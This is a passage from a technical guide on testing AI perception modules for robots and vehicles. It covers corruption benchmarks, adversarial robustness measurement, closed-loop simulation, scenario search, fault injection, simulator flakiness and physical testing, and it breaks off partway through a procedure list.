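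An average over all test conditions can hide a serious fault in one of them. Suppose that 90% of the robot's test pictures show daylight, where the detector finds 98% of people, and 10% show dusk, where it finds 60%. The overall figure is 94%, even though the detector misses 40% of people at dusk.

Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, avoid this by setting a separate pass mark for each condition. Their example is a driverless regional train with a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. The requirement is

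*P*(*D*ᵢ) ≥ *v*ᵢ for every condition *i*,

where *D*ᵢ is the test data for condition *i*, *P* is the performance score and *v*ᵢ is the pass mark. The conditions include sensor noise, bad light, bad weather, dust or droplets on the lens, and partly hidden track. Experts in safety, AI and railways set each pass mark according to how likely the condition is and how much harm a failure could do.

The list of conditions may be incomplete, so Schnitzer and colleagues also require a search for unknown weaknesses. They leave out adversarial attacks because these are very unlikely according to the train's risk analysis, and they require a team of experts to approve that argument in writing.

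### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced the standard set of computed corruptions. They started from the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 15 corruptions in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
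- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of every picture. The resulting benchmark is called ImageNet-C.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare every network with AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. If *E*(*s*,*c*) is a network's error rate on corruption *c* at severity *s*, its corruption error is

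CE(*c*) = [sum of *E*(*s*,*c*) over the five severities] ÷ [the same sum for AlexNet].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better. Here is the calculation for an invented network and two of the corruptions, with invented error rates in per cent:

| | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
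| Fog, new network | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 60 | 210 |
| Fog, AlexNet | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Glass blur, new network | 50 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 85 | 360 |
| Glass blur, AlexNet | 60 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 90 | 400 |

The corruption error is 210 ÷ 350 = 60% for fog and 360 ÷ 400 = 90% for glass blur, and their mean is 75%.

The new network may do better because it makes fewer errors on any picture. To separate this from robustness to corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative corruption error, which subtracts the error on clean pictures from each term. Suppose the clean error is 20% for the new network and 40% for AlexNet. The relative error is then (210 − 100) ÷ (350 − 200) = 73% for fog and (360 − 100) ÷ (400 − 200) = 130% for glass blur. The mean is 102%, so the new network loses slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet, even though it makes fewer errors overall.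 Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same for ResNet-50, a widely used network, which had an mCE of 76.7% and a relative mCE of 105%.

Later networks have improved on this. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, a 2024 comparison, reports that ResNet-50 was 80% accurate on clean pictures and 44% accurate on snowy ones, while a newer network called DeiT scored 85% and 69%. Snow lowered accuracy by 36 points for ResNet-50 and by about 16 for DeiT.

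The mCE is useful for comparing networks under fixed conditions, but it is a poor basis for approving a particular product. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% is an average over 15 corruptions, including 57% for brightness and 89% for glass blur. Each corruption has equal weight, however often it occurs in deployment, and none of them is rain. The severity levels also have no physical unit. Level 3 fog can't be converted into a visibility in metres, so a pass at that level does not establish that the robot's detector works when visibility is 100 metres.

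Developers can also train a network on the same corruptions used to test it. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage this and ask researchers who do it to say so, because earlier work found that training on one type of blur did not protect a network against other types. They provide four extra corruptions to use during development, so that the original 15 can remain unseen until the final test.

### Norm-bounded adversarial tests

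Corruption tests measure average performance. For the upload service that screens for weapons, where an attacker can edit the file, testers also need the worst case, which they state as a maximisation problem:

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + *δ*), *y*) over *δ*, subject to ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Here *x* and *δ* are again the picture and the change, *y* is the correct label and *f* is the network. The loss *L* is a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the correct answer. Every pixel value in the altered picture must also stay between 0 and 1, so that it remains a valid picture.

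The norm ‖*δ*‖ measures the size of the change, and the bound *ε* limits it. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. With *ε* = 2/255, each value may change by up to two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The L0 norm counts the changed pixels, so a small bound lets a few pixels change completely. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and a bound on it permits many tiny changes or a few larger ones.

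A small L∞ bound rules out stickers and also some changes that people barely notice. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change the values along sharp edges by far more than 2/255.

A network can classify ordinary pictures very accurately and still do very badly on altered ones. Berghoff and colleagues' network that scored 99.0% on ordinary pictures was robust to L∞ changes on almost none of the signs, while their less accurate network was robust on about half.

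Testers usually report robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the network classifies correctly and for which the attack program finds no harmful change within the bound. The program cannot try every change, since even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values to adjust. Any harmful change it finds proves that the network fails on that picture, but it may miss others, so a weak attack makes the network look better than it is. Suppose a network classifies 850 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and harmful changes exist for 600 of those. The true robust accuracy is 25%, but if the attack program finds harmful changes for only 200 of the 600, the measured figure will be 65%.

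In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues ran 102 attacks against nine networks, gave each attack the same computing budget, and scored it by how close it came to the attacks' best combined result. One well-known attack scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Both versions were meant to implement the same method, but they differed in details such as the number of restarts. A tester using the second library would have reported a much more robust network.

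Testers can guard against this by running several attacks whose code somebody has checked against the original, and counting a picture as a failure if any of them succeeds. They should also plot robust accuracy over a range of *ε*, because a single value can make a network look more robust than it is. The plot also helps them check the attack, because robust accuracy should be zero once *ε* is large enough to replace the whole picture with another one. If it isn't, the attack is broken. A formal proof that no harmful change exists would be better, but Berghoff and colleagues reported in 2021 that the methods for producing such proofs did not work on networks of practical size.

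### Whether computed corruptions predict real ones

Testers add synthetic fog to recorded inputs because waiting for real fog is slow. This method is useful only if detectors that work well in synthetic fog also tend to work well in real fog.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran the first very large comparison of this kind. They tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions, making about a billion predictions in total. Some conditions used computed corruptions or norm-bounded attacks. Others used unmodified photographs from new sources, such as ImageNetV2, a test set built by repeating the original ImageNet procedure.

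A more accurate network usually does better on every test set, so raw scores on computed and real changes will rise together even if the corruption test adds no information. Taori and colleagues therefore defined effective robustness:

*ρ*(*f*) = acc₂(*f*) − *β*(acc₁(*f*)).

Here acc₁ is the network's accuracy on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the changed set, and *β* is the accuracy that ordinary networks with the same acc₁ achieve on the changed set. For example, suppose that ordinary networks with 80% accuracy on the standard set fall to 70% on the changed set, and those with 90% fall to 80%. A network that falls from 80% to 75% then has an effective robustness of +5 points, while one that falls from 90% to 76% has −4, although its accuracy on the changed set is higher.

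Measured this way, robustness to computed corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation between networks. For norm-bounded attacks the correlation was −0.05, which is close to zero. Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness on several kinds of real change, and even that helped only a little and not in every case.

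This is strong evidence against treating a good corruption score as a sign of general robustness. It is weaker evidence on whether computed fog predicts real fog, because ImageNetV2's photographs differ from the originals in how people selected them, not in the weather. Taori and colleagues acknowledge that particular corruptions might predict particular real changes.

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, came closer to that narrower question by changing the light and the camera. In a dark room they displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen and photographed them with the ceiling lamps on and off, at many combinations of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The result, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs. They then trained versions of ResNet-50 with different kinds of altered pictures and compared the accuracy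 of each on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-ES:

| Altered pictures used in training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Basic computed changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| Basic and heavy computed changes | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Basic computed changes and real photographs from the test room | 51.4% | 54.5% |
| All three | 57.9% | 53.7% |

In both comparisons, adding heavy computed changes raised the score on computed corruptions by about six points and lowered the score on real ones by about one point. The drop is too small to be more than weak evidence of harm, but a developer who tested only on ImageNet-C would have reported a large improvement that did not appear on real corruptions. In a separate comparison, a ResNet-50 trained with heavy computed changes scored 11 points higher on ImageNet-ES than a plain one, but it had also trained on a much larger set of pictures, so the gain may have come from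 that.

Accuracy depended heavily on camera settings. A ResNet-50 scored 86% on the original pictures, 32% on photographs taken with automatic exposure, and 80% with the best fixed settings. DINOv2-g, a much larger and newer network, fell only from 95% to 84% with automatic exposure. Testers should therefore record the camera's settings with the pictures and repeat the test if a software update changes how the camera sets exposure.

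A screen gives off its own light, so it doesn't respond to a lamp as a solid object would. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced a successor, ImageNet-ES Diverse, to cover more kinds of light. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the new dataset replaces the screen with printed pictures and the two lighting conditions with six. Printed pictures are still flat and cannot cast shadows on themselves.

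Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, compared computed weather with real weather directly. Their networks label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. They tested each network on clear pictures with the ImageNet-C corruptions added, and again on photographs of similar streets in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The average score on computed corruptions had a correlation of 0.76 with the score on the real photographs, but individual conditions varied widely:

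| Computed corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues go too far in concluding that computed corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers need not collect real pictures of such conditions. They did not control for accuracy on clear pictures, so part of the 0.76 probably arises because better networks do better everywhere, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed. They also used only the middle severity level. Computed frost predicted performance in real fog better than computed fog did, so a corruption's name is a poor guide to the real condition it stands in for. One possible reason is that the computed fog does not vary with distance, whereas real fog hides a far pedestrian more than a near one.

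Even a perfect correlation would only mean that the tests rank networks in the same order. A detector could find 90% of people in computed fog and 60% in real fog, and still be the best of ten detectors in both. Computed corruptions are therefore reasonable for choosing between detectors, particularly where somebody has checked the corruption against real pictures. But testing the claim that the robot's detector finds 95% of people in fog requires photographs of people in real fog.

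### Altering real data where real examples are scarce

Recorded photographs sometimes include too few examples of dangerous conditions. Schnitzer and colleagues have this problem with the train, since an operator cannot wait for every dangerous combination of weather, light and obstruction to occur in front of a camera. They alter real pictures to represent the missing conditions, for example by changing brightness and contrast to imitate different light. The pictures still show a real track and landscape recorded by a real camera, and only the disturbance is computed.

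Schnitzer and colleagues require two checks before anyone relies on artificial data. The network's average performance on real and artificial pictures must differ by no more than a fixed amount. Its neurons must also show similar patterns of activity for both, because a network can reach the same score on two sets of pictures while processing them differently. The two sets should match in other respects, such as the objects they show, or the comparison will measure those differences instead. Schnitzer and colleagues don't claim that passing these checks is sufficient.

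Both checks need some real examples of the condition, but far fewer than a full test would. Suppose the robot's testers have only 40 pictures of people in real fog. If the detector finds 90% of the people in them, the margin of error is about nine points, which is too wide to support a claim that it finds 95%. But if it finds 90% of people in computed fog and only 60% in the 40 real pictures, the computed fog is clearly too mild, and the testers can correct it before applying it to thousands of other pictures.

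### What digital testing does best

Digital testing can run more trials at lower cost, and repeat them more exactly, than any other kind of testing. Taori and colleagues' billion predictions would be impractical with a real camera in real weather. Testers can also rerun the same files after every software update. If they have saved the altered pictures and fixed any random choices in the software, a changed answer must come from the update, whereas in a street test it could also come from a change in the weather.

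Digital testing allows enough trials to find faults that ordinary accuracy figures miss. AI Singapore tested a network that identifies a person's action from the positions of their joints. The original version scored 65.3% on the ordinary test set, and a version retrained on altered data scored 64.3%. But in 5,000 rounds of tests with mirrored poses, DeepHunter found 2,193 errors in the original and 94 in the retrained version. The tests only mirrored the poses, so they do not show that the retrained network would perform any better with a hidden arm or a badly placed joint.

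Testers can also look for what the failures have in common. Berghoff and colleagues sorted the signs that their smaller network got wrong and found groups such as those in direct sunlight and those in very dim light. If the delivery robot's failures included a group in direct sunlight, testers would have a good reason to schedule a physical run towards a low sun, which would also show whether the robot still stops in time.

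## Simulated testing, where the module's outputs change its later inputs

In a closed loop, a module's errors can build up, cancel out or lead the system into situations that no stored image shows. A steering network is a simple example.

### How errors of the same size lead to different outcomes

Suppose a small test car drives at 1.4 metres per second along a straight lane 52 centimetres wide. Its steering network makes it head one degree too far to the right. The car then moves sideways at 1.4 × sin 1° metres per second, or about 2.4 centimetres per second. The car's centre starts 26 centimetres from the edge of the lane and crosses it after about 11 seconds.

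Now suppose the heading is one degree too far right for one picture and one degree too far left for the next. At 20 pictures a second, the car moves 1.2 millimetres to the right and then 1.2 millimetres back, so it stays in its lane. An open-loop test that reports the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, regardless of direction) gives both networks a score of one degree.

Averaging the signed errors would distinguish these two networks, but it would miss other networks that leave the lane. A network that errs to the right for 15 seconds and then to the left by the same amount for 15 seconds has an average signed error of zero, but the car leaves the lane before the error changes direction.

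The drift is faster if the error is in the angle of the wheels, because the car then follows a curve. A car with 30 centimetres between its axles would leave the same lane in about two seconds if it held its wheels one degree off.

These calculations assume that the errors don't depend on where the car is, but in practice they do. The network may see that the car is off centre and steer back, or the view from the edge of the lane may be so unlike its training pictures that its errors grow. A recorded drive can't show which will happen. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) points out that recorded data quickly become unrealistic once the car leaves the recorded path.

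### Whether open-loop tests find closed-loop failures

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Haq, Shin and colleagues ran offline and online tests on three public networks that steer a car from camera images. They created 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, by varying 32 features such as road shape, weather and traffic.

A network failed the open-loop test if its mean absolute error was 2.5 degrees or more, and the closed-loop test if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of the lane. Haq and colleagues chose 2.5 degrees to match that distance. A car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour and heading 2.5 degrees off course drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds, which they took as a cautious figure for a driver's reaction time.

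| Network | Closed-loop failures in 90 scenarios | Closed-loop failures that the open-loop test missed | Open-loop failures | Open-loop failures with no closed-loop failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 37 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 15 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 24 | 1 |

The open-loop tests missed 150 of the 224 closed-loop failures. In one scenario, the error was below one degree in every image, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the centre. Large open-loop errors nearly always came with a closed-loop failure. The two exceptions were close to the thresholds, and the car would have strayed further on a longer road.

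The result for large errors is less impressive than it looks, because these networks failed so often. Their developers had trained them on a single video, while the scenarios included snow, rain and fog. The networks failed 83% of closed-loop runs, so always predicting failure would have been right 83% of the time. Failing the open-loop test was a somewhat better predictor, since networks that failed it in a scenario also failed the closed-loop run 97% of the time. But networks that passed it still failed the closed-loop run 77% of the time, so passing was very weak evidence that the car would stay in its lane.

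Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions in which the two tests reliably agree, so engineers could skip the slower one. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting agreement was right only 71% of the time.

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) repeated an earlier version of this experiment and reached a different conclusion. They objected that the original study averaged the error over the whole drive, so a long accurate stretch could hide a few bad seconds. The original study also took the correct steering angles from the simulator's autopilot, which followed a different path from the network and therefore saw different images.

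Stocco and colleagues instead looked only at the images from just before each failure. They matched each one to the most similar labelled image in the training set and used its label as the correct answer. With this method, the network's errors agreed closely with the car's failures, both in a simulator and on a small radio-controlled car. Errors built up in most of the image sequences that led to a failure.

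The two results are compatible. Stocco and colleagues took their images from closed-loop runs that had already failed, so they showed that engineers can trace a failure back to the network's errors. An ordinary stored test set contains few images from a car that is about to leave its lane, so a test on it could still miss the failure. However, their criticism of averages applies to open-loop testing, so a report should give the error over the worst few seconds of each drive as well as the overall average.

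### Whether hiding a sign makes a car run it

Open-loop tests can also exaggerate a weakness. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested three published attacks that hide a Stop sign from an object detector by covering part of the sign with a printed pattern. They used four detectors, in five pairings of attack and detector.

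The researchers printed full-size signs and filmed them from distances of 45 metres down to 4 metres, as a passing car would see them. They measured how often each detector found each sign in each of nine distance ranges. A simulated car combined those detection rates with a planner, speed and steering control, and a tracker that remembered signs, as the commercial cars did. It approached the sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

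The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of pictures on average, depending on the combination, but the car never ran the sign. It needed about 15 metres to brake from 30 miles per hour. One attack hid the sign 53% of the time overall, but only about 10% of the time when the car was 15 to 20 metres from the sign, so the tracker had already stored the sign by the time the car had to start braking.

The overall success rates were also a poor measure of the attacks' effect. The 71% rate, for an attack on the detector YOLO v2, is an average over the nine ranges. Five of those ranges were beyond 20 metres, where YOLO v2 could not detect even an ordinary Stop sign. An ordinary sign would have a "success rate" of 66% by the same calculation.

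Wang and colleagues then designed new patterns for the distances between where the sign is first detected and where the car must brake. Against the newer YOLO v5, these raised the overall success rate from 41% to 62%. The car ran the sign in 80% of runs at 30 miles per hour and 100% at 35, up from zero at both speeds, so this attack was far more dangerous than one with a higher success rate of 71%.

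The original attacks sometimes caused failures too. At 35 miles per hour with gentle braking, one of them made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with one tracker setting and 50% with another. It never did so at those settings when the car braked harder. With an unmodified version of a published T-shirt design that hides pedestrians, collisions occurred in about 47% of runs. There are no matching figures for an ordinary shirt, so the collision rates don't show how many of the collisions the design caused.

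The simulation may make the attacks look weaker than they are, because it dropped detections at random, independently for each picture. Real misses often come in runs, because glare or an awkward angle lasts for several pictures, and a tracker typically stops tracking a sign only after several misses in a row. Suppose the detector misses the sign in half of all pictures and the tracker stops tracking it after six misses in a row. The chance that the detector misses it in six given pictures is 1.6% if the misses are independent, but can be as high as 50% if one cause affects all six. Testers can avoid this problem by running the real detector on simulated pictures, although the result then depends on how good the pictures are.

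### Defining the scenarios

To run simulated tests on the delivery robot, testers first describe the situations it may meet. Zhong and colleagues distinguish three levels of detail:

- A *functional scenario* is a description in words, such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van as the robot approaches".
- A *logical scenario* gives a range for each parameter. The pedestrian might walk at 0.5 to 2.5 metres per second and appear 2 to 8 metres ahead, in anything from daylight to dusk.
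- A *concrete scenario* has exact values, such as 1.4 metres per second, 3.2 metres and dusk. The simulator can run only scenarios of this kind.

They also describe a five-layer scheme for sorting the parameters, which works as a checklist. For the robot, the layers would be the shape and surface of the pavement; fixed features such as crossing signals; temporary changes such as roadworks; people and other moving objects; and weather and light.

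The number of combinations quickly becomes too large to test. Haq and colleagues' 32 features allow more than 2³² combinations, and one scenario took up to 20 or 30 minutes to simulate. At 20 minutes each, running them all on one computer would take more than 160,000 years. Haq and colleagues instead used *pairwise coverage*, in which every combination of values for any two features occurs in at least one scenario. This needed only 90 scenarios, but it can miss a failure that requires three conditions at once, such as rain, dusk and dark clothing.

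Parameters chosen independently can also produce impossible scenarios. Haq and colleagues wrote rules to prevent this, including one that limited the car to 20 kilometres per hour on steep, curved roads. A rule for the robot's simulator might exclude snowfall at 25°C.

### Stating the failure as a measurable quantity

A program has to be able to check the result of every run. To check the claim that the robot stops at least one metre short of a person, the program finds the smallest distance between the two while the robot was moving, and records a failure if that is less than one metre.

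A distance is more useful than a pass or fail result. Runs that end with margins of 1.05 metres and 4 metres both pass, but only the 1.05-metre margin is small enough that a slightly faster pedestrian might cause a failure.

Testers should also exclude failures that no robot could avoid. Suppose the robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and slows by 2 metres per second every second. It travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.56 metres while braking, a total of 0.86 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 1.5 metres ahead and stands still, the robot can't stop a metre short of her, however good its detector is. Such runs can still show that the robot is too fast for narrow pavements, so testers should report them separately. For cars, Zhong and colleagues argue that a system should, where possible, avoid accidents that other drivers cause, so excluding every run in which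 somebody else was at fault would be too lenient.

### Searching for failures

The simplest search chooses parameter values at random. If 1% of the combinations of values in the logical scenario cause a failure, 300 random runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but if 0.01% do, the chance is 3%.

A *guided search* uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the scenarios in which the robot came closest to the pedestrian, changes or combines their parameters, runs the new scenarios and repeats. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model that uses a scenario's parameters to predict the distance between the robot and the pedestrian. It then runs the scenario that looks most useful, either because the predicted distance is small or because the prediction is very uncertain.

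Guided searches don't always do better than random ones. Earlier work had found that a search based on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how to make the driving system fail, outperformed random search. When Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) repeated that work in *Reinforcement learning for online testing of autonomous driving systems*, the guided search did no better than random search. It did better after they changed the learning algorithm and the feedback it received. Testers should therefore compare a guided search with a random search that uses the same number of simulations. The random search also gives them an unbiased sample of the logical scenario.

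A guided search can't estimate how often the robot will fail in use, because it deliberately seeks out the worst cases. If 40 of its 1,000 runs fail, the failure rate on the street isn't 4%. *Importance sampling* also runs dangerous scenarios more often than they occur, but then corrects for having done so. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of scenario *x* in deployment and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate over *N* runs is

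(1/*N*) × the sum of *F*(*x*) · *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

where *F*(*x*) is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a pedestrian who steps out suddenly. In 1,000 random runs, testers would expect only one such encounter. They instead have the pedestrian step out suddenly in half of the 1,000 runs, and the robot fails 50 of those 500. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 ÷ 1,000, or one in 10,000 encounters.

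A single failure among the 500 ordinary encounters would raise this estimate to about 21 in 10,000, because it would have a weight of 0.999 ÷ 0.5, or about 2. The estimate also assumes that one encounter in 1,000 is sudden. If the true figure is two in 1,000, the contribution from sudden encounters doubles. The method therefore needs enough runs of ordinary encounters and good data on how often dangerous situations occur in deployment.

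Guided searches also tend to find unrealistic scenarios, because they push parameters towards whatever causes a failure. If the simulator allows a pedestrian to run backwards at nine metres per second, the search may concentrate on scenarios where one does. As with altered pictures, people have to check a sample of the failures. If a failure couldn't happen on the robot's route, testers should add a rule that excludes it and restart the search, because most of the earlier runs may have tested similar scenarios.

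### Replaying failures and grouping them by cause

For every failing run, testers should save the concrete scenario, the software versions and the random seeds, which determine the simulator's random choices. They should then replay the run to check whether the failure recurs.

A search can return hundreds of failures with the same cause. If the robot always misses people in dark coats at dusk, a guided search that finds this failure will keep generating scenes with dark coats. To look for causes, testers can replace one part of the system at a time with a perfect version. Suppose a search finds 60 failures, and in 45 of them the robot stops correctly once the simulator supplies perfect bounding boxes in place of the detector's. The detector contributed to those 45, and testers can sort them further by light, clothing and distance. The other 15 have some other cause, such as late braking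 or a mistake in the planner. After engineers fix the most common cause, testers should run the search again, because that cause may have hidden others.

Simplifying a failing scenario also helps, because a smaller one is easier to understand. *Delta debugging* automatically removes parts of the scenario, such as a parked van or a second pedestrian, and keeps each removal if the robot still fails.

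### Injecting faults

Testers can also use *fault injection*, which means causing a fault on purpose to see how the system responds. In simulation, they can make a robot drop an object or move its arm too late without damaging anything. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) used fault injection on a digital twin of a two-armed robot. Two kinds of learned control program each performed six tasks, such as handing a block from one arm to the other or opening a microwave door.

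Their method has three stages. The first creates the tests. Tian and colleagues collected published reports of unsafe robot behaviour and turned them into eight kinds of fault:

- hiding the target object from the camera
- leaving the target out of the instruction
- swapping two roles in the instruction
- moving or turning an object
- changing an object's friction
- overriding a command to the gripper
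- delaying the movements of one arm
- changing when one hand releases an object during a handover

Software rejects tests that make no sense, such as a handover fault in a task without a handover. It also fixes the order and random seeds of the tests before the first one runs, so earlier results can't influence later tests.

The second stage runs each test and checks that the fault really took effect. If the software sent a command to delay the arm but the records don't confirm a delay, the test is invalid and doesn't count as a pass. The third stage compares the recorded positions, contacts and timings with the safety requirements, and separately checks whether the robot completed its task. Each run then has one of six outcomes:

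1. The computer system failed.
2. The test was invalid.
3. The fault took effect, but the robot never met the dangerous situation.
4. The robot failed at its task without breaking a safety requirement.
5. The robot met the danger and handled it safely.
6. The robot met the danger and broke a safety requirement.

Robots can complete a task and still behave unsafely. In one test, the instruction "place the container on the plate" was changed to "place the plate on the ...". The robot released an object in the wrong place, which broke a safety requirement, and then completed the original task. Checking only the final result would have counted this as a success. Of 515 valid tests in the main comparison, 182 had a safety failure, and in 82 of those the robot also completed its task.

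Tian and colleagues compared EAST with two simpler ways of choosing faults. One picked at random from the permitted faults, and the other always applied the first suitable rule. Each method had 600 attempts, divided into five rounds. There were 74 possible combinations of task, control program and fault.

| Method | Valid tests | Safety failures | Different patterns of failure | Combinations with a valid test in each round |
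|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAST | 515 | 182 | 27 | 63 |
| Random | 546 | 197 | 39 | 53–59 |
| First suitable rule | 600 | 248 | 8 | 12 |

The rule-based method found the most failures but the fewest patterns, so counting failures alone would have ranked the least informative method first. EAST covered the most combinations, but the random method found more patterns than EAST. A tester who wants evidence about every kind of fault would therefore prefer EAST, although random choice would have been better here for discovering as many different failures as possible.

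It is less clear how many of the failures the faults caused. An earlier experiment tested each kind of fault in 200 runs. Leaving out the target, swapping roles, moving an object, changing its friction and delaying an arm each produced 67 or 68 safety failures. Such different faults would not normally produce almost the same number of failures, so the control programs may have behaved unsafely in about a third of these runs for other reasons.

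Tian and colleagues recorded no safety failures in 1,600 control runs in which the fault had no effect. But they count a run as a safety failure only if the robot met the danger that the fault creates, so a run without an effective fault can hardly qualify. A tester using this method should apply the same safety checks to runs with and without the fault, and attribute only the difference in failures to the fault. Tian and colleagues also did not repeat any of the tests on a physical robot.

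### Simulators that give different results on repeated runs

A simulator should produce the same result whenever it runs the same scenario with the same software and random seeds, but many don't. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) found significant variation when the driving simulator CARLA repeated tests from the same starting conditions. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists possible causes, including physics calculations, image rendering and programs that run at the same time. For example, if the detector and the simulator run in parallel, a busy computer may deliver the detector's box slightly later in one run than in another, so the robot brakes at a different point.

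Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails without any change to the test or the software. Estimates vary widely for how many simulation tests are flaky. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, depending on how it defined a failure. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about one-third of driving scenarios in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky. These figures come from different systems and use different definitions, so testers need to measure the rate in their own setup.

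Testers can measure the simulator's own variation by running a few scenarios 20 times each with a fixed list of motor commands in place of the robot's software. Any difference in the robot's path must then come from the simulator. The 2021 study of game engines recommends recording the largest deviation of any moving object at any time and comparing it with the variation that the test can tolerate. If the robot must stop at least one metre from the pedestrian and its position varies by three centimetres between runs, stopping at 1.01 metres is not a clear pass.

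Some variation between runs comes from the system under test. A lift-control system in the delta-debugging paper, for example, may send different lifts when the same test is repeated. Testers should remove variation that comes from the simulator as far as they can, for example by fixing the random seeds and the order in which programs run. If the deployed system behaves randomly, they should keep that behaviour and measure how often it leads to failure.

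A search makes the problem worse because it picks out failures. Suppose a quirk of the simulator makes the robot fail at random in 1% of runs. A search through 2,000 scenarios will return about 20 failures even if nothing is wrong with the robot. If testers rerun each of the 20 scenarios five times, only about one is likely to fail again, whereas a repeatable failure will occur every time. *SensoDat* (2024), a set of sensor data from simulated cars, notes that a flaky test doesn't necessarily reveal a fault in the system, because the test code alone may cause the flakiness. Flakiness also disrupts delta debugging. If the robot happens to pass after the program removes an irrelevant van, the program may wrongly treat the van as necessary for the failure.

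The 2022 study discarded its flaky tests, which was reasonable for building a clean dataset, but discarding them when making a safety claim could hide a real problem. If a robot fails a scenario 30% of the time, it has a 70% chance of passing a single run but only a 3% chance of passing all ten of ten runs. Testers should repeat runs that are close to the threshold as well as those that fail, and report the number of failures for each scenario, such as "failed 3 of 10 runs", because this is more informative than a pass or a fail.

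## Physical testing in the laboratory, on the track and in the field

A physical test includes effects that nobody thought to put in a simulator, but its conditions change from one run to the next. Testers have to control as many of those conditions as they can and record the rest.

### What only a physical test includes

Light passes through a lens to a sensor, and software sets the exposure, before the delivery robot's detector receives a picture. Low sun can scatter inside the lens and wash out part of the picture. Under a bright sky, automatic exposure may make a person in a doorway appear as a dark shape. Materials also affect what the camera records. Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen shows, glossy paper reflects the sun, and a pattern on a jacket folds as the wearer moves.

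The detector's output then passes through the robot's computer to its motors and brakes. Commands may arrive later as the computer heats up. Brakes also wear, and wet leaves reduce the tyres' grip. If the robot touches something, the result depends on the shape and stiffness of both surfaces. Real pedestrians also react to the robot, and some will step in front of it to see whether it stops.

In *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025) review 237 papers, mostly on attacks and defences. They argue that the close links between perception, planning and control create weaknesses that digital tests rarely reveal.

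A physical test can reveal a failure without showing what caused it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, gives two examples. One team blamed its failures on flexing in a low-cost hand but did not measure the flexing. Another team listed four possible causes of its robot's disappointing physical results, including a faulty thumb used in most trials, but ran no experiment to separate their effects. Inspecting the hardware before every session would at least have ruled out the thumb as a cause.

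### A procedure for any physical test

Before the first run, testers write down the claim, the acceptance criterion, the conditions and the number of runs. They then follow the same steps in every setting:

1. **Fix and record the conditions.** Measure the light with a meter, and measure distance and angle from marks on the ground. Take the speed from the robot's movement, because the robot may not reach the speed that the software requested. Record camera settings, software versions, temperature and battery charge as well.
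2. **Include a control.** If the test concerns a patterned jacket, repeat it with a plain one. Otherwise a missed detection might have nothing to do with the pattern.
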